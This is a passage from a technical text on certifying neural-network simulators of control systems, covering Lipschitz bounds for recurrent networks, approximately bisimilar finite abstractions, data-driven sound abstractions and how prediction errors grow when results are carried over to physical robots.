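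Much tighter bounds are possible for small recurrent networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) studies networks that predict the water levels in a system of tanks. It bounds all N steps of a run as one function, which avoids multiplying a worst case by itself N times. The certified bounds were about 1% above the largest sensitivity found by searching for short sequences, and about 30% above it for long ones. If each of the N actions is off by at most δ, the final prediction is off by at most δ√N times the certified constant. For four steps of the vehicle that constant is 2, which again gives 0.2 m.

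They trained their networks to be stable. Without stability, they explain, a small difference may keep growing, and no single Lipschitz constant covers runs of every length.

A simulator that reads a history has an additional problem. The state of the ANYmal D network is a window of 32 observations and actions, and most of the next window is copied from the last one. A difference in a recent observation therefore keeps its full size one step later, so L can't be below 1 if all entries count equally. Any fading shows up only over many steps or with a distance that gives older entries less weight.

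### Finite models with a proven precision

Control theorists have built finite models whose error stays below a chosen limit forever. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, call two systems ε-bisimilar if one can pair their states so that

- paired states have outputs at most ε apart, and
- whenever either system takes a step, the other can take a step that leads to another pair.

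Unlike containment, this relation works in both directions. If no controller can do a task in the finite model, even with the task's tolerances loosened by ε, then none can do the original task in the real system.

The construction puts a grid over the states and another over the inputs, and it needs a condition called incremental input-to-state stability. For two runs from the states x and y with the inputs u and v, the distance between them after time t must be at most

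β(|x − y|, t) + γ(‖u − v‖)

where ‖u − v‖ is the largest difference between the inputs, β shrinks to zero as time passes, and γ is zero for identical inputs. In other words, the system gradually forgets where it started, and small differences in the inputs have limited effects.

Let τ be the length of a step, η the spacing of the state grid and μ that of the input grid. Pola and colleagues prove that the finite model has precision ε if

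**β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε**

Suppose the model and the system are ε apart at the start of a step. By the end, that difference has shrunk to β(ε, τ). Rounding the input adds at most γ(μ), and rounding the new state adds at most η/2. The total is again at most ε, so the model and the system stay within ε of each other at every later step.

With Lipschitz constants, the condition becomes Lε + Bμ + η/2 ≤ ε. If L is 0.9, B is 1 and both grids have a spacing of 0.1 m, ε must be at least 1.5 m. If L is 1 or more, no ε satisfies the condition.

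Their example is a pendulum with strong friction, whose angle and angular velocity stay between −1 and 1. For a precision of 0.25 they use steps of two seconds and only 25 states. But the input grid has a spacing of 0.00015, which gives 20,001 torques between −1.5 and 1.5, far more than the roughly 100 inputs in Vaandrager's rule of thumb for automata learning.

Pola and colleagues also show what can go wrong without stability. In their counterexample, the state grows exponentially and there is no input to correct it. Two starting points that share a symbolic state move apart until no single output is within ε of both. Such a system has no finite or even countably infinite model at any precision.

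The vehicle isn't stable in this sense either, because two vehicles that start 1 m apart and take the same actions stay 1 m apart. It still has an approximately bisimilar model, because the definition lets the two systems take different actions. Rounding each distance in any run before a collision to the nearest 0.1 m gives a run whose actions are multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 3. Every real run therefore stays within 0.05 m of a run with representatives, however long it lasts.

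A margin of 0.05 m is therefore enough for a requirement about distances alone, checked over all possible actions, but not for one about particular symbols, because the matching run can use different symbols. For example, four actions of 2.34 all have the symbol 2.3, but the matching run uses 2.3, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.4. A simulated robot may not allow such corrections, because a small change to its joint targets usually can't undo an arbitrary difference in 45 observed numbers.

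### Versions from data and for neural dynamics

In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) distinguish complete abstractions, such as bisimilar models, from sound ones, which are over-approximations. The standard construction of complete abstractions still relies on incremental stability. For example, *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) builds an approximately bisimilar model to plan a robot arm's movements, and assumes that the underlying linear system is asymptotically stable. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) relies on monotonicity instead and also covers models built from data.

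Sound abstractions don't need stability. For each cell of states and each representative input, one calculates a region containing every possible next state and adds a transition to every cell that the region touches. In the version that Samari and colleagues describe, the region accounts for all states in the cell but only the representative input, so one would have to widen it by Bδ to cover the other inputs. For the vehicle with distances and actions both in tenths, a step of about 2.4 from about 10 m could then end in any of three cells.

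One can build such models from data by starting the system from every point of a grid, recording one step from each, and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between the points. Samari and colleagues consider this mainly suitable for simulators, which are easy to restart, and neural simulators are no exception. But the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. Ten values for each of the 45 numbers in one ANYmal D observation would require 10⁴⁵ starts.

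Even the stability condition can be tested on a black box. In *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025) train a second network to compute a distance between two states that shrinks at every step when both states receive the same input. They check this at sampled points and require a large enough margin to cover the points in between. The result depends on their estimates of the unknown system's Lipschitz constants. They demonstrate the method on a system with a single state variable and on an electric motor.

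When the weights are available, one can build a finite model of the network directly. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022) bounds the network's output above and below with linear functions over each cell of states. It then uses these functions to bound the probability of moving from that cell to any other. The bounds hold for every state in the cell and do not assume stability.

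One can also make a network stable during training. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) imposes incremental stability as a constraint on the weights, and *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for another class of recurrent networks. Pola and colleagues' approach would suit such simulators. However, *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) notes that such conditions for one common type of recurrent network are conservative, so they exclude some stable networks. A stable network is also the wrong model for an unstable machine. If a tiny difference in a robot's step decides whether it falls, a simulator in which small differences die out will predict the same outcome whether or not the robot falls.

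None of these papers learns an automaton from queries, and no published work seems to have used their bounds to transfer a result proved about a learned automaton to a neural simulator.

### From the simulator to the physical world

A verdict about a neural simulator is not yet a verdict about the physical system it imitates. Suppose the network's prediction for a single step is never off by more than p. Each step of the comparison then adds Bδ + p instead of Bδ, so the distance between the physical system and the run with representatives is at most

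(Bδ + p)(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

For the vehicle with δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, this is 0.24 m after four steps. With L = 1.5, it is 6.8 m after ten steps.

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) derives the same growth for prediction errors alone. It describes L above 1 as "the norm rather than the exception" in tasks where small differences grow, such as handling objects with a lot of contact. More accurate training then extends the reliable horizon only slowly. Under strong assumptions about the dynamics, *Certified World Models* (2026) gives a formula in which the horizon grows with the logarithm of the one-step accuracy. If errors grow by half at every step, a network that is ten times as accurate gains fewer than six steps, or about a tenth of a second at the ANYmal D network's rate.

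The number p is also hard to establish, because it has to hold for every state and action that the proof covers, and a test error is usually an average over recorded situations. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) shows how to certify such a bound over a whole region with a solver that searches for a point where the network's error is too large. But the solver needs the equations of the original system, and engineers often train a simulator because they don't have those equations. Samari and colleagues write that the mismatch between a model identified from data and the true system "remains difficult to quantify".

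An engineer can at least check the assumption while the robot is running by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. If the error exceeds p after allowing for sensor noise, the proof no longer applies, though the engineer may find out too late to prevent an accident.
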